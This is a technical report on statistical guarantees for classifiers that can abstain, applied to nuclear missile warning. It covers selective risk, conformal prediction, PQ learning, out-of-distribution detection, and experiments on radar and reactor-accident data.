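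Waiting would be less dangerous if forces and command posts could survive an attack. Wallace told Banner that a secure command system would let an official look at a doubtful warning and say "we can wait", because backup commanders on submarines could still respond if the warning turned out to be real. Such a system would also reduce the adversary's incentive to attack, since striking first would not prevent retaliation. Officials could then resolve many doubtful warnings by waiting. As Marsh notes, if missiles were due in 10 minutes and nothing has exploded after 15, there was probably no launch.

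An abstention need not delay the response. A classifier can report "cannot tell" as quickly as "threat", and officers can start checking at once. Forcing it to choose a label would give them no more information, and a wrong "no threat" could delay the response longer than an abstention because nobody would be checking. The deterrence argument therefore counts mainly against rules that make people wait after an abstention. It is hardest to rebut for submarine-launched missiles, where people may have time only to accept the machine's label or fall back on a decision they made before the alarm.

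## What can be guaranteed about an abstaining classifier

A classifier that abstains only on hard events could save officers time in a crisis, but a government would want to know beforehand how often the classifier will mislabel events and how often it will abstain. Chow's rule can't guarantee either rate, because its thresholds are right only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate near them. Statisticians have proved several guarantees that hold even when the probabilities are wrong. Each depends on an assumption about how live events relate to the data used to build the classifier, and these assumptions often fail in missile warning.

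### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

The standard definitions come from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Let f(x) be the label that the classifier would give to input x, and let y be the correct label. Let g(x) be 1 if the classifier gives its label and 0 if it abstains, and let ℓ be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Then

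coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / coverage

where E is the average over all the events the classifier will meet. Nobody has seen all of those events, so engineers can only estimate both figures from a sample.

Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. At full coverage, selective risk is the ordinary error rate. As coverage shrinks, the curve falls if the classifier tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If confidence were unrelated to errors, abstaining would not lower selective risk and the curve would be flat.

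*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) measures points on this curve for a neural network that sorts small photographs into ten classes.

| Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6.5% |
| 96% | 4.9% |
| 85% | 1.5% |
| 79% | 0.9% |

Between the first two rows, each error avoided cost about two abstentions. Between the last two rows it cost about eleven.

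El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that a classifier can sometimes achieve zero risk, meaning that it never gives a wrong label, by labeling an event only when every rule that fits the training data gives the same label. This guarantee holds if the data contain no noise and the true rule is among those considered. With a finite set of possible rules, the share of events the classifier labels approaches 100% as training data accumulate. With an infinite set, even one limited to straight-line boundaries, there are some distributions of events for which any classifier that guarantees zero risk must abstain on everything.

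### Setting a threshold on held-out data

A designer who can accept some errors can use Geifman and El-Yaniv's method. It requires held-out data, which are labelled events not used in training. The designer chooses a target for selective risk and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails.

The method ranks the held-out events by confidence, tries a threshold in the middle of the ranking and counts the errors above it. It then calculates the highest true error rate b that is reasonably compatible with so few errors, by solving

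Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ′

where m is the number of events above the threshold, k is the number of errors among them and δ′ is the share of δ allotted to this step. If b is below the target, the method tries a lower threshold so that the classifier can label more events. Otherwise it tries a higher one.

Suppose a designer has 1,000 held-out events and accepts a 5% chance of failure. The search takes ten steps, so each step is allowed a 0.5% chance. If 900 events lie above a threshold and the classifier mislabels five of them, the observed selective risk is 0.56%, but the method can guarantee only that the true risk is at most 1.6%. With no errors, the guaranteed limit would be 0.59%.

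The guarantee holds even if the classifier's confidence is poorly calibrated, because the method uses confidence only to rank events. A poor ranking reduces coverage but does not invalidate the guarantee. On the photographs, about 5,000 held-out images were enough to guarantee an error rate below 1% with probability 99.9%, at 79% coverage. The guarantee requires the held-out and live events to be independent draws from the same distribution.

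### Separate guarantees for harmless and hostile events

Even if that assumption held, selective risk would be the wrong target for missile warning, because a classifier that labels everything "no threat" is almost never wrong when attacks are rare. The threshold method would not expose this problem, because if one event in 100,000 is an attack, a held-out sample of 5,000 events would contain no attack about 95% of the time, and the classifier would then make no errors on it. Geifman and El-Yaniv left open how to control false positives and false negatives separately.

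The remedy is to limit the error rate separately for harmless events and for attacks. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) studies how to meet both limits while abstaining as little as possible. Abstaining on events where the two classes overlap can make both limits achievable, as it can with the Neyman-Pearson ceilings on false alarms and misses.

A designer also has to decide whether to measure the miss rate over all attacks or only over those the classifier labels. Suppose a classifier faces 100 attacks, abstains on 90, labels five correctly and misses five. It has missed 5% of all attacks but half of the attacks it labelled. Officers need both figures, since with only the lower one they could underestimate how often the classifier labels an attack "no threat" when it does not abstain. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026)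 gives a way to limit the error rate among labelled cases for both classes at once, with a finite-sample guarantee.

Finding the data is harder. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) describes a procedure that can add an error limit to almost any classifier that produces a score. To keep the error rate in one class below α with probability 1 − δ, the procedure needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) held-out events from that class. A 1% limit on misses at 95% confidence would require at least 299 attacks, and no real nuclear missile attack is on record. More training data could lower the error rate in the other class but would not reduce the number of held-out attacks needed.

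*Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) aims to use limited data to build a classifier that makes at most one false negative in the worst case without simply labelling everything positive. It uses extreme value theory, which estimates how often values will fall beyond the observed range from the shape of the distribution's tail. The classifier's miss rate on new data may be higher than estimated, so its thresholds need a safety margin. In missile warning, the tail would have to be estimated from test launches or simulated attacks, and nobody can check whether a real attack would follow the same distribution.

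### Conformal prediction on a small example

Conformal prediction starts from a set of possible labels and removes those that fit the event badly. If exactly one label remains, the classifier gives it, and otherwise it abstains. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) works out the resulting error rates.

Suppose a classifier uses only infrared brightness, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the training data, harmless events have an average brightness of 20 and attacks have an average of 60. The classifier measures how strange an event is for each label by its distance from that label's average. The designer then takes nine further events of each kind as calibration data and records their distances:

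- Harmless: 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12, 15, 22
- Attack: 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 13, 17, 24

A new event arrives with a brightness of 27. If it is harmless, its distance is 7, and five of the nine harmless distances are at least that large. Its p-value for "harmless" is therefore (5 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.6, where the added ones count the new event itself. If it is an attack, its distance is 33, which is larger than all nine attack distances, so its p-value for "attack" is (0 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.1. The designer has set an error limit, ε, of 0.1 and removes any label whose p-value is at or below ε. Only "harmless" remains, so the output is "no threat".

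| Brightness | p-value for "harmless" | p-value for "attack" | Labels left | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Harmless | "No threat" |
| 66 | 0.1 | 0.7 | Attack | "Threat" |
| 40 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Both | Abstain, ambiguous |
| 95 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Neither | Abstain, novel |

This method separates Hu's two kinds of abstention, which officers might handle differently. An ambiguous event needs another measurement that distinguishes the two labels, while a novel one may need someone to find out what the object is.

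If a new attack is the same sort of event as the nine calibration attacks, its distance is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten. The classifier removes the label "attack" only if that distance is the largest, which has at most a one-in-ten chance of happening. It can miss an attack only by removing that label, so it misses at most 10% of attacks. By the same argument, it gives a false alarm on at most 10% of harmless events. The designer can set a different limit for each class.

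Scarce data make this classifier abstain more. With nine calibration attacks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.1, so under a 1% limit on misses the classifier could never rule out "attack" and therefore never output "no threat". It would need at least 99 calibration attacks to clear any event under that limit. For a warning system, abstaining too often is much better than confidently labelling everything harmless.

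The limits are easy to misread, however. The 10% is the share of attacks that the classifier misses, and the share of its labels that are wrong can be much higher. With pooled calibration, which uses one limit for all events together, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues show that the error rate among single labels is

σ = (ε − P(no labels left)) / P(one label left)

Suppose ε is 5%, and the classifier has no labels left for 1% of events and one label left for 20%. Then σ is 0.04/0.20, so a fifth of the labels it gives are wrong. An officer told that the system was "95% reliable" would be badly misled. Nobody can calculate σ exactly for each class separately, because that requires knowing how often attacks and harmless events each end up with no labels.

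The 10% limit also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set could produce a classifier that exceeds it. To be 95% sure of staying below 10% with 500 calibration events, the designer would have to set the method's limit to about 4.5%. This correction is too crude for very rare errors, because a limit of one in 10,000 would require about 150 million calibration events, whereas a binomial bound would require about 30,000.

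Pooling the classes would avoid the shortage of attack data, but it would remove the protection against misses. A pooled 10% limit allows the classifier to mislabel every attack, since attacks make up far less than 10% of events. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) notes that common classes dominate a pooled guarantee and that the usual per-class methods need labelled calibration examples of each class. Even a classifier that only had to tell missile types apart would face this problem, since a new type might have no examples to spare for calibration. The paper's method sets thresholds for classes without those examples and improves results for the worst-served class, but its guarantee still covers only the pooled average.

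Research on identifying plants and animals has run into the same problem with rare species. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, found that existing methods either left rare species out of the prediction sets too often or produced extremely large sets. They propose methods for choosing a compromise between the two. Designers of a warning classifier with many possible types would have to make the same choice, and large sets would make the classifier abstain often.

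### How novelty, crisis and deception break the guarantee

Conformal prediction assumes that calibration and live events are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the events is equally probable. A live event could then just as easily have appeared in the calibration data. This assumption fails for nuclear attacks because the calibration attacks would be test launches or simulations.

The classifier abstains on novelty only when an object is unusual in something the classifier measures, so it can mislabel a new kind of object. If a research rocket had a brightness of 62, its distance from the attack average would be 2 and its p-value for "attack" would be 0.9, so the classifier would label it "threat". The Norwegian rocket of 1995 was not unusual enough in speed or flight path for the classifier to abstain on those measurements.

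A crisis changes how often attacks occur. This changes selective risk but does not by itself invalidate the separate guarantees, because each concerns only one class. Suppose a classifier labels every event, misses 10% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one harmless event in 10,000. Its selective risk is about 0.01% when one event in 100,000 is an attack but 0.11% when one in 100 is. Harmless events in a crisis also look different from peacetime ones, so the limit on false alarms no longer holds.

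An adversary can deliberately break exchangeability. If they know the calibration distances, they can try to give an attack a brightness of 27, so that the classifier labels it "no threat", or a brightness of 40, so that the classifier abstains. The one-in-ten limit applies to attacks that fall randomly among the calibration attacks, so it doesn't cover an attack designed to be an exception.

### What abstention makes possible when anything can change

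Some guarantees hold even if the live events have nothing in common with the training data. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) defines a PQ learner, where P is the distribution of the training events and Q is the distribution of the live events. A PQ learner must make few errors on events from Q and rarely abstain on events from P, whatever Q is.

Without abstention, no such guarantee is possible. A classifier trained only on events from one part of the sky learns nothing about the rest, and if forced to label events there, it could be wrong every time. Abstention alone is not enough, because an adversary who finds one input that the classifier mislabels can send copies of it indefinitely. The classifier therefore also needs to see a batch of the new inputs, though not their labels.

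The algorithm, called Rejectron, works as follows:

1. It fits a classifier to the labelled training data.
2. It searches for a rival that gives the same labels on the training data but different labels on many of the new inputs.
3. It abstains wherever the two disagree.
4. It repeats the search until no rival disagrees with the classifier on more than a small share of the new inputs.

Suppose every attack in the training data was both bright and fast, and every harmless event was dim and slow. One rule might rely on brightness and another on speed. The two rules would agree on all the training data but disagree on new objects that were bright and slow. If there were many such objects, Rejectron would find the disagreement and abstain on them.

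The proof works because the true rule is one of the possible rivals. If the classifier were wrong on many of the new inputs it still labelled, the true rule would disagree with it on those inputs while agreeing on all the training data. The search would have found that disagreement and continued. The guarantee holds even if an adversary knows everything about the classifier and chooses every new input.

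Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this on handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, they took one misclassified example and made 3,000 nearly identical copies of it. SelectiveNet, a neural network trained to abstain when unsure, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 77% on the test set with the copies. A simple version of their method detected the copies because it was given so many of them at once.

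The guarantee requires a lot of data. For a linear rule based on nine measurements, with a million labelled events and a million unlabelled ones, the theorem limits errors to about 6.8% of new events and abstentions to about 3.4% of familiar ones, with 95% confidence. Actual performance may be much better than these limits. To guarantee abstention on no more than one familiar event in 10,000, with errors at twice that rate, the same formula would require about 200 billion events of each kind. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in general. Halving the limits takes about four times as much data, but only about twice as much when P and Q are the same.

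Coverage can also fall sharply. The share of new events on which the classifier abstains is at most the share for familiar events plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of events. If that distance were 0.5 in this example, the classifier might abstain on up to 53% of new events. If the two distributions did not overlap at all, it might abstain on all of them.

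Three features of missile warning make PQ learning hard to apply:

- The limit covers all new events together, so it has the same weakness as selective risk. If attacks were rare, a classifier could miss every one and still meet the limit.
- The guarantee assumes that the same measurements always have the same correct label. The Norwegian rocket and a Trident missile could look alike on radar, and the difference lay partly in a launch notice that the radar could not detect. If even the best rule is wrong 1% of the time, no learner can guarantee to keep both errors and abstentions below about 3.5%.
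- The algorithm needs a batch of live inputs before it decides when to abstain. A warning system has such a batch if an adversary sends hundreds of similar decoys, but not when the first unfamiliar missile appears.

PQ learning looks more useful for reviewing past data. Engineers could run it each night on the previous day's unlabelled tracks to find regions where the classifier's labels are no longer well supported. The classifier could abstain in those regions the next day.

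### Deciding when to hand over a developing event

A radar track develops over several sweeps, so a classifier may be reliable at first and unreliable later. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extended PQ learning to sequences of decisions. The learner imitates an expert, using recordings of the expert's situations and actions in a training environment but only the situations in the new environment.

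The algorithm, SeqRejectron, chooses one policy and a small committee of other policies that fit the training recordings equally well. The chosen policy acts until any committee member disagrees with it, then stops. Goel and colleagues prove that the committee's size need not grow with the length of the sequence. Treating each step as a separate PQ problem would require far more data for long sequences.

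They tested a simplified version in five simulated tasks, where the learner could hand control to the expert. In a task where the pendulum was heavier than in training, the method closed 99.8% of the performance gap between the unaided learner and the expert, while handing over in 2.4% of familiar episodes. In a walking task with weakened motors, it closed 51% of the gap. In one version of a video game, handing over late was worse than not handing over at all, because the expert could no longer recover.

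A warning classifier could use a similar committee and hand a track to officers at the first disagreement. However, the theory assumes that the expert can take over at any time without any loss, which does not hold for officers who receive a track three minutes before impact. The theory also requires recordings of an expert in the new environment, which may not exist before deployment, and it does not guarantee a fixed limit on how often the classifier will hand over tracks there.

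### Limits on detecting unfamiliar and altered inputs

A classifier can abstain whenever a separate detector flags an input as out-of-distribution, but *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) concludes that no single detector should be expected to work everywhere. The paper proves that a detector trained without unfamiliar examples cannot, in general, approach the best possible performance as its training data grow if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. This can be impossible even when they do not overlap, because the training data do not show where the familiar region ends.

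*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that detection is learnable if every unfamiliar input lies more than some fixed distance from all familiar ones. If the familiar inputs also fit within a region of limited size, a designer can calculate in advance how much data is enough. Without that limit, the learner will still eventually succeed, but no single sample size is enough in every case.

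Whether a gap exists depends on what the sensors measure. The moon is much farther away than any missile, so a classifier given each echo's true distance could have distinguished the 1960 moon echoes from missiles. More radar data of the same kind might not have produced a gap for the 1995 rocket, but the launch notice would have.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) considers adversaries who can alter an input by up to some distance r. A robust detector must label the original correctly and, for each altered version, either give the right label or abstain. Tramèr proved that anyone with such a detector could build a classifier that never abstains and gives the right label despite alterations of up to r/2.

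A detector that withstands alterations of r can be turned into a classifier that withstands alterations of r/2. Given an altered input, the classifier searches everything within r/2 of it for an input that the detector labels rather than abstains on, and uses that label. The search always succeeds because the original input is within r/2. Every input searched is within r of the original, so any label the detector gives there must be right. Conversely, a classifier that withstands alterations of r/2 can be turned into a detector that withstands alterations of r.

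The search is usually too slow to run, so the result is mainly useful for checking claims that seem implausibly strong. Tramèr found that 12 of 14 published detectors, if they performed as claimed, would imply a classifier far more robust than any then known. Tramèr and other researchers had broken many such detectors in earlier tests. Engineers buying a detector of spoofed signals could check the seller's figures the same way.

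The theorem counts an abstention on an unaltered input as an error, so a system allowed to abstain on 30% of ordinary events would have an easier task than the one the theorem covers. PQ learning also avoids the result, by examining a whole batch of suspect inputs and adjusting where it abstains. Tramèr's detector must evaluate each input alone, as a warning system must when only one object is in the sky.

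### Which guarantees a warning system could use

| Guarantee | What it assumes | Could a warning system meet the assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Selective risk below a target | Live events come from the same distribution as held-out ones | Perhaps in peacetime, but a classifier that misses every attack could pass |
| No errors, by unanimous agreement | No noise, and the true rule is among those considered | No, because harmless and hostile objects can give the same measurements |
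| Limit on the false-alarm rate | Enough held-out harmless events that resemble live ones | Yes in peacetime, if sensors and traffic stay the same; doubtful in a crisis |
| Limit on the miss rate | Enough held-out attacks that resemble real ones | Not for nuclear attack; possibly for air defence during a long war |
| Conformal limits for each class | Calibration and live events in that class are exchangeable | As for the two limits above, though scarce attack data lead to abstention |
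| PQ learning | A fixed labelling rule and a batch of unlabelled live inputs | Partly, for reviewing past tracks or repeated decoys; not for a first event |
| Sequential handover | Recordings of experts in the new setting, and a free handover | No, because officers need time to take over |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | A clear gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | For some objects, if the sensors measure the right thing |
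| Detection of small alterations | Methods about as strong as a classifier robust to half the alteration | Only for small alterations, or with many abstentions on ordinary events |

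## Experiments with unfamiliar inputs

To learn how a classifier behaves when live events are unlike its calibration data, researchers train it on one dataset, test it on another and check whether it abstains on the inputs it would mislabel.

### Signals and measures

An abstaining classifier needs a number to compare with its threshold. Most experiments use one of these signals:

- Top-class probability is the highest probability that the classifier assigns to any label. If a track gets 70% for "missile", 20% for "aircraft" and 10% for "satellite", the signal is 0.7.
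- Disagreement is the spread of answers among several networks that engineers have trained on the same data from different random starting points. Engineers call such a group an ensemble.
- Distance from the training data uses features, the numbers that a network calculates from an input before it chooses a label. An input is unfamiliar if its features lie far from those of every training example.

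Top-class probability requires no extra computation. But Tamang and colleagues point out that using it to reject unknown objects assumes those objects will get low probabilities, which is hard to ensure because an object can be unknown in many ways.

An ensemble can show uncertainty that a single probability doesn't. If five networks each give a track a 60% probability of being a missile, the track is probably ambiguous. If three networks give "missile" 100% and two give "aircraft" 100%, the average is still 60%, but the networks disagree because the training data don't determine the answer, as is often the case for unfamiliar inputs. Rejectron uses the same idea when it searches for a rival classifier.

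Researchers usually measure a detector of unfamiliar inputs by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Many papers also report the false-positive rate at 95% detection, which is the share of familiar inputs the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. A false positive here means that the classifier abstains needlessly, not that it raises a false alarm about an attack.

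An AUROC describes a detector's performance on one pair of data sets. *GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a detector whose familiar data were CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The detector scored 0.999 when the unfamiliar images were faces, 0.842 when they were house numbers, and only 0.554 when they came from CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other things. A high score on very strange inputs is therefore little evidence that a detector would flag a new missile that resembles an old one.

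AUROC also does not account for how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a detector has a false-positive rate of 20% when it detects 95% of unfamiliar events, and one event in 100 is unfamiliar. Out of 10,000 events, the classifier would abstain on 95 unfamiliar ones and 1,980 familiar ones, so fewer than 5% of its abstentions would be on unfamiliar events.

### The gap to an ideal abstainer

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real classifiers with an ideal one that always abstains on its own errors first. If a classifier is right on a share a of all inputs, the ideal accuracy at coverage c is

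ideal accuracy = 1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

The selective classification gap is the ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy at the same coverage. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 inputs out of 100. At 90% coverage, an ideal abstainer would drop the ten errors and be 100% accurate. At 95% coverage, it would have to keep five of those errors, so its accuracy would be 90/95, or 94.7%. If the real classifier is 96% accurate at 90% coverage, its gap is four percentage points.

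They attribute the gap to five causes:

- Some inputs have no certain label, so even the best rule would get some of them wrong.
- The network may be too simple to learn the best rule.
- Its confidence may be higher on some errors than on some correct labels, which is a ranking error.
- A finite test set adds sampling error.
- Training may be imperfect, or live data may differ from training data.

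Temperature scaling, the most common way to calibrate a neural network, does little to fix ranking errors. A network calculates a raw score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number, T, before the conversion. A T above 1 makes an overconfident network less confident without changing which labels it chooses.

With two labels, adjusting T cannot change the order in which the network ranks inputs by confidence, so a classifier with coverage fixed at 90% abstains on the same 10% of inputs as before. With three or more labels the order can change, but Rabanser and Papernot show that this requires an unusual coincidence in the raw scores. In their example, two inputs have top-class probabilities of 0.576 and 0.512 when T is 1. When T is 3, the probabilities are 0.411 and 0.428, so the inputs swap places.

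The experiments used CIFAR-100 and three networks of different sizes. Temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Self-adaptive training, which relabels doubtful examples during training, narrowed the gap slightly. An ensemble of five networks narrowed it the most, because averaging their answers changes the ranking.

Calibration still matters for a warning classifier because Chow's thresholds are probabilities, such as 0.999, and an overconfident classifier would label events as threats when their true probability is below the threshold. Temperature scaling can correct overconfidence on average. But if some errors have higher confidence than most correct labels, no threshold can remove those errors without also removing most of the correct labels.

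Engineers can check for ranking errors by training a small second network to predict the first network's mistakes from the first network's features. If it predicts them better than the first network's confidence does, that confidence is missing information the features contain. On CIFAR-100, the second network predicted mistakes much better than top-class probability did, but barely better than the ensemble did. A warning centre could run this check on routine events, though it would reveal only the kinds of mistake that those events produce.

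Rabanser and Papernot then changed the test data. One test used CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, fog and noise, at increasing severity. In another, a network checked medical images for cancer, using test images from a hospital system that was absent from the training data. The gap widened in both tests, and in the photographs it widened further as the damage got worse.

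Lower accuracy alone would not have this effect, because the ideal accuracy is calculated from the classifier's own accuracy and falls with it. The classifiers made more errors and also became worse at choosing when to abstain. The hospital result is more worrying for warning systems because nobody designed the images to be difficult. Moving a classifier to a new radar site could plausibly cause a similar change.

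The gap weights all errors equally, so a miss counts the same as a false alarm. Rabanser and Papernot leave unequal weights to future work.

### Whether to combine signals

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) tested whether adding a distance signal helps, using a single network that labelled 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Each signal was used to pick out the network's 708 errors among 10,000 images. Gogulapati also used up to 1,000 held-out images to find the highest coverage at which each signal could be used to guarantee an error rate below 5%.

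| Signal | AUROC for finding errors | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted labels | Guaranteed coverage, 250 held-out images | Guaranteed coverage, 1,000 held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 0.923 | 8 | 71% | 85% |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | None | 62% |
| Probability, entropy and distance combined | 0.881 | 34 | None | 81% |

(Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the labels. On its own it did about as well as top-class probability.)

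Adding distance made the classifier worse, especially among the labels it scored as most reliable. It also made the 5% limit harder to guarantee. With 250 held-out images, no threshold on either signal that used distance could guarantee the limit, so the classifier would have abstained on everything. Calibration data are usually scarce in missile warning, which is a reason to prefer a simple signal unless a more complex one has been shown to work better.

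Despite its name, *ShiftGuard* includes no test on shifted data. Gogulapati trained the network only once and used a basic distance measure, the distance from an input's features to the average features of its predicted class. The result is evidence that this distance is a poor guide to ordinary mistakes on familiar inputs, but it doesn't show whether distance is useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

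### Missing evidence

An input can be incomplete without looking strange. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) studied this with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model. The model answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos and reported its confidence in each answer. It received up to 18 still frames from each video in one test and six in another.

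| | Up to 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported confidence | 0.832 | 0.804 |
| Error rate if the model answers everything | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Coverage at a confidence threshold of 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Selective risk at that threshold | 9.4% | 9.3% |

Removing two-thirds of the frames lowered the model's average confidence by only about three percentage points. Ortiz concludes that the model does not detect when it lacks evidence, but this comparison probably overstates the problem. The remaining six frames were often enough to answer the question, so the error rate rose by only about four percentage points. The threshold also worked, since coverage fell and selective risk stayed the same.

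Another of Ortiz's tests is more persuasive. Ortiz gave the model six frames from only the first half of each video, or only the second half, and measured top-class probability instead of reported confidence. Accuracy was 82% with the whole video, 77% with the first half and 79% with the second, while the average top-class probability was almost unchanged, at 0.87, 0.86 and 0.87 respectively. The largest drop in accuracy amounts to only about 15 questions, so its exact size is uncertain.

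Warning sensors lose evidence in similar ways. Cloud can hide the start of a missile's burn, a radar can miss several sweeps, and a communication link can drop part of a track. Early in a flight, as with the Kuril Islands launch of March 1980, most of the track is missing because the missile has not flown it yet.

Top-class probability and distance from the training data may not reveal that a track is incomplete. Each measurement that does arrive may look normal, so a fragment of a track could lie close to the training data. If the classifier learned mostly from complete tracks, it might label the fragment as confidently as it labels a complete track.

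Ortiz suggests limiting confidence to what the available evidence can justify, but has not built a system that does so. A crude version for radar would abstain until the radar had completed a minimum number of sweeps. That minimum could not be very high because there is so little time to decide.

### Radar images of vehicles and ships

The experiments in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) are closer to military sensing. The researchers work mainly at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, and their images come from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from the echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite receives. MSTAR is a set of such images of military vehicles, released in the late 1990s. SAMPLE pairs real MSTAR images of ten vehicle types with simulated versions.

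The researchers trained 50 networks on simulated images, adding heavy random noise to the images so that the networks would cope better with real ones. The networks differed only in their random starting points. For each test image, the researchers measured the distance from its features to those of the nearest training image. They set the threshold so that about 1% of familiar images would count as unfamiliar. The table gives the range for the four networks they studied most closely.

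| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a steeper angle (two vehicle types) | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of objects, or pure noise | 100% | No correct label exists |

If the networks had abstained whenever the distance test flagged an image, they would have withheld labels for between 48% and 92% of the simulated images without noise. More than nine in ten of those labels would have been correct.

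On real images from similar angles, the test let too many errors through. Between 8% and 24% of the images that passed it still got the wrong label. For the most accurate of the four networks, abstaining on 32% of the images lowered the error rate from 13% to 8%. For the least accurate, abstaining on 30% lowered it from 31% to 24%. Distance was therefore somewhat useful for identifying errors, but using it meant abstaining on many images. Rainey and colleagues conclude that a test for unfamiliar inputs cannot replace a measure of how well the classifier performs on them.

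The researchers trained all 50 networks in the same way, but the networks' average accuracy on the steeper-angle images ranged from 11% to 96%. A good result from one network is therefore weak evidence that a copy retrained from scratch would also do well. This variation suggests that disagreement among the networks might have been a useful reason to abstain, but the researchers did not test this.

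Results on MSTAR may also look better than they should because classifiers can use the background to identify vehicles. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing the background from the images cut a classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%, while hiding the vehicle cut it to 27%. The classifier had apparently learned to recognise the ground around each vehicle, and earlier researchers had warned that training and test images share identical backgrounds. Such a classifier could confidently label a new vehicle on familiar ground instead of abstaining.

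Rouzoumka and colleagues also tested their detector on HRSID and SSDD, two public sets of radar images of ships. The detector measures how inconsistent an image-generating model's output becomes when the input is flipped, rotated or shifted. The researchers used a model trained on ordinary photographs and did not retrain it on radar data. They treated patches of empty sea from HRSID as familiar inputs and patches with a ship or its wake as unfamiliar.

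For ships from HRSID, Rouzoumka and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.853 and a false-positive rate of zero at 95% detection. These figures cannot both be right, because a detector that detects 95% of ships without flagging any empty sea must have an AUROC of at least 0.95.

The AUROC was a perfect 1.000 for ships from SSDD. But all the images of empty sea came from HRSID, so the detector may have picked up differences between the two data sets rather than the ships. The task is also easier than the one a threat classifier faces, because it only requires telling a ship from empty water, not a new type of ship from a known one.

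### Withheld reactor accidents

Withholding whole categories from training is a more realistic test, and it requires data with enough categories to leave some out. *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026) describes SCOPE, a system that diagnoses simulated accidents at a nuclear power plant from sensor readings. Reactor accidents resemble missile attacks in that they develop over time and there are very few real ones to learn from.

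SCOPE's developer trained it on four families of accident, including loss of coolant and steam line breaks, and withheld 11 other categories until the final test. The main results include only the five withheld categories that had at least 82 simulated runs each, because the other six had one run each.

SCOPE divides each run into overlapping windows of readings and measures how far each window lies from the training data. It abstains on the whole run if any window is too far away, so it has many chances to abstain needlessly. If a familiar run had 100 independent windows, each with a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, the run would have a 63% chance of triggering an abstention. Overlapping windows are not independent, so this simple calculation does not give the true figure.

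The developer solved this by calibrating on full trajectories. SCOPE takes the largest distance from each of 142 familiar runs held out of training, and conformal calibration sets the threshold from those 142 distances. The limit then applies to whole runs, however strongly the windows within a run depend on each other. A radar track has the same structure, because a classifier that checks it on every sweep also gets many chances to abstain.

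The paper calls a needless abstention on a familiar accident a "false alarm". The table uses this report's terms.

| Limit on needless abstentions | Actual needless abstentions | Abstentions on the five main unfamiliar families |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.2% | 83% |
| 5% | 3.8% | 83% |
| 1%, without a safety margin | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1%, with a safety margin | 0% | 0% |

The safety margin allows for familiar runs that differ somewhat from the calibration runs. With needless abstentions limited to 1%, the margin required more calibration runs than the 142 available, so the threshold became infinite and SCOPE met the limit by never abstaining. A specification for a warning classifier would therefore also need to set a minimum rate of abstention on unfamiliar events.

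The average of 83% combines very different rates for the five families. SCOPE abstained on nearly every run from four of them, but on only 9% of runs with moderator dilution, an accident in which conditions in the reactor change slowly. Most windows from those runs stayed close to the training data. When the developer withheld each of the four original families in turn, SCOPE detected three of them almost every time but steam-line breaks only 36% of the time, because they resembled accidents still in its training data. The Norwegian rocket of 1995 was hard to recognise for a similar reason.

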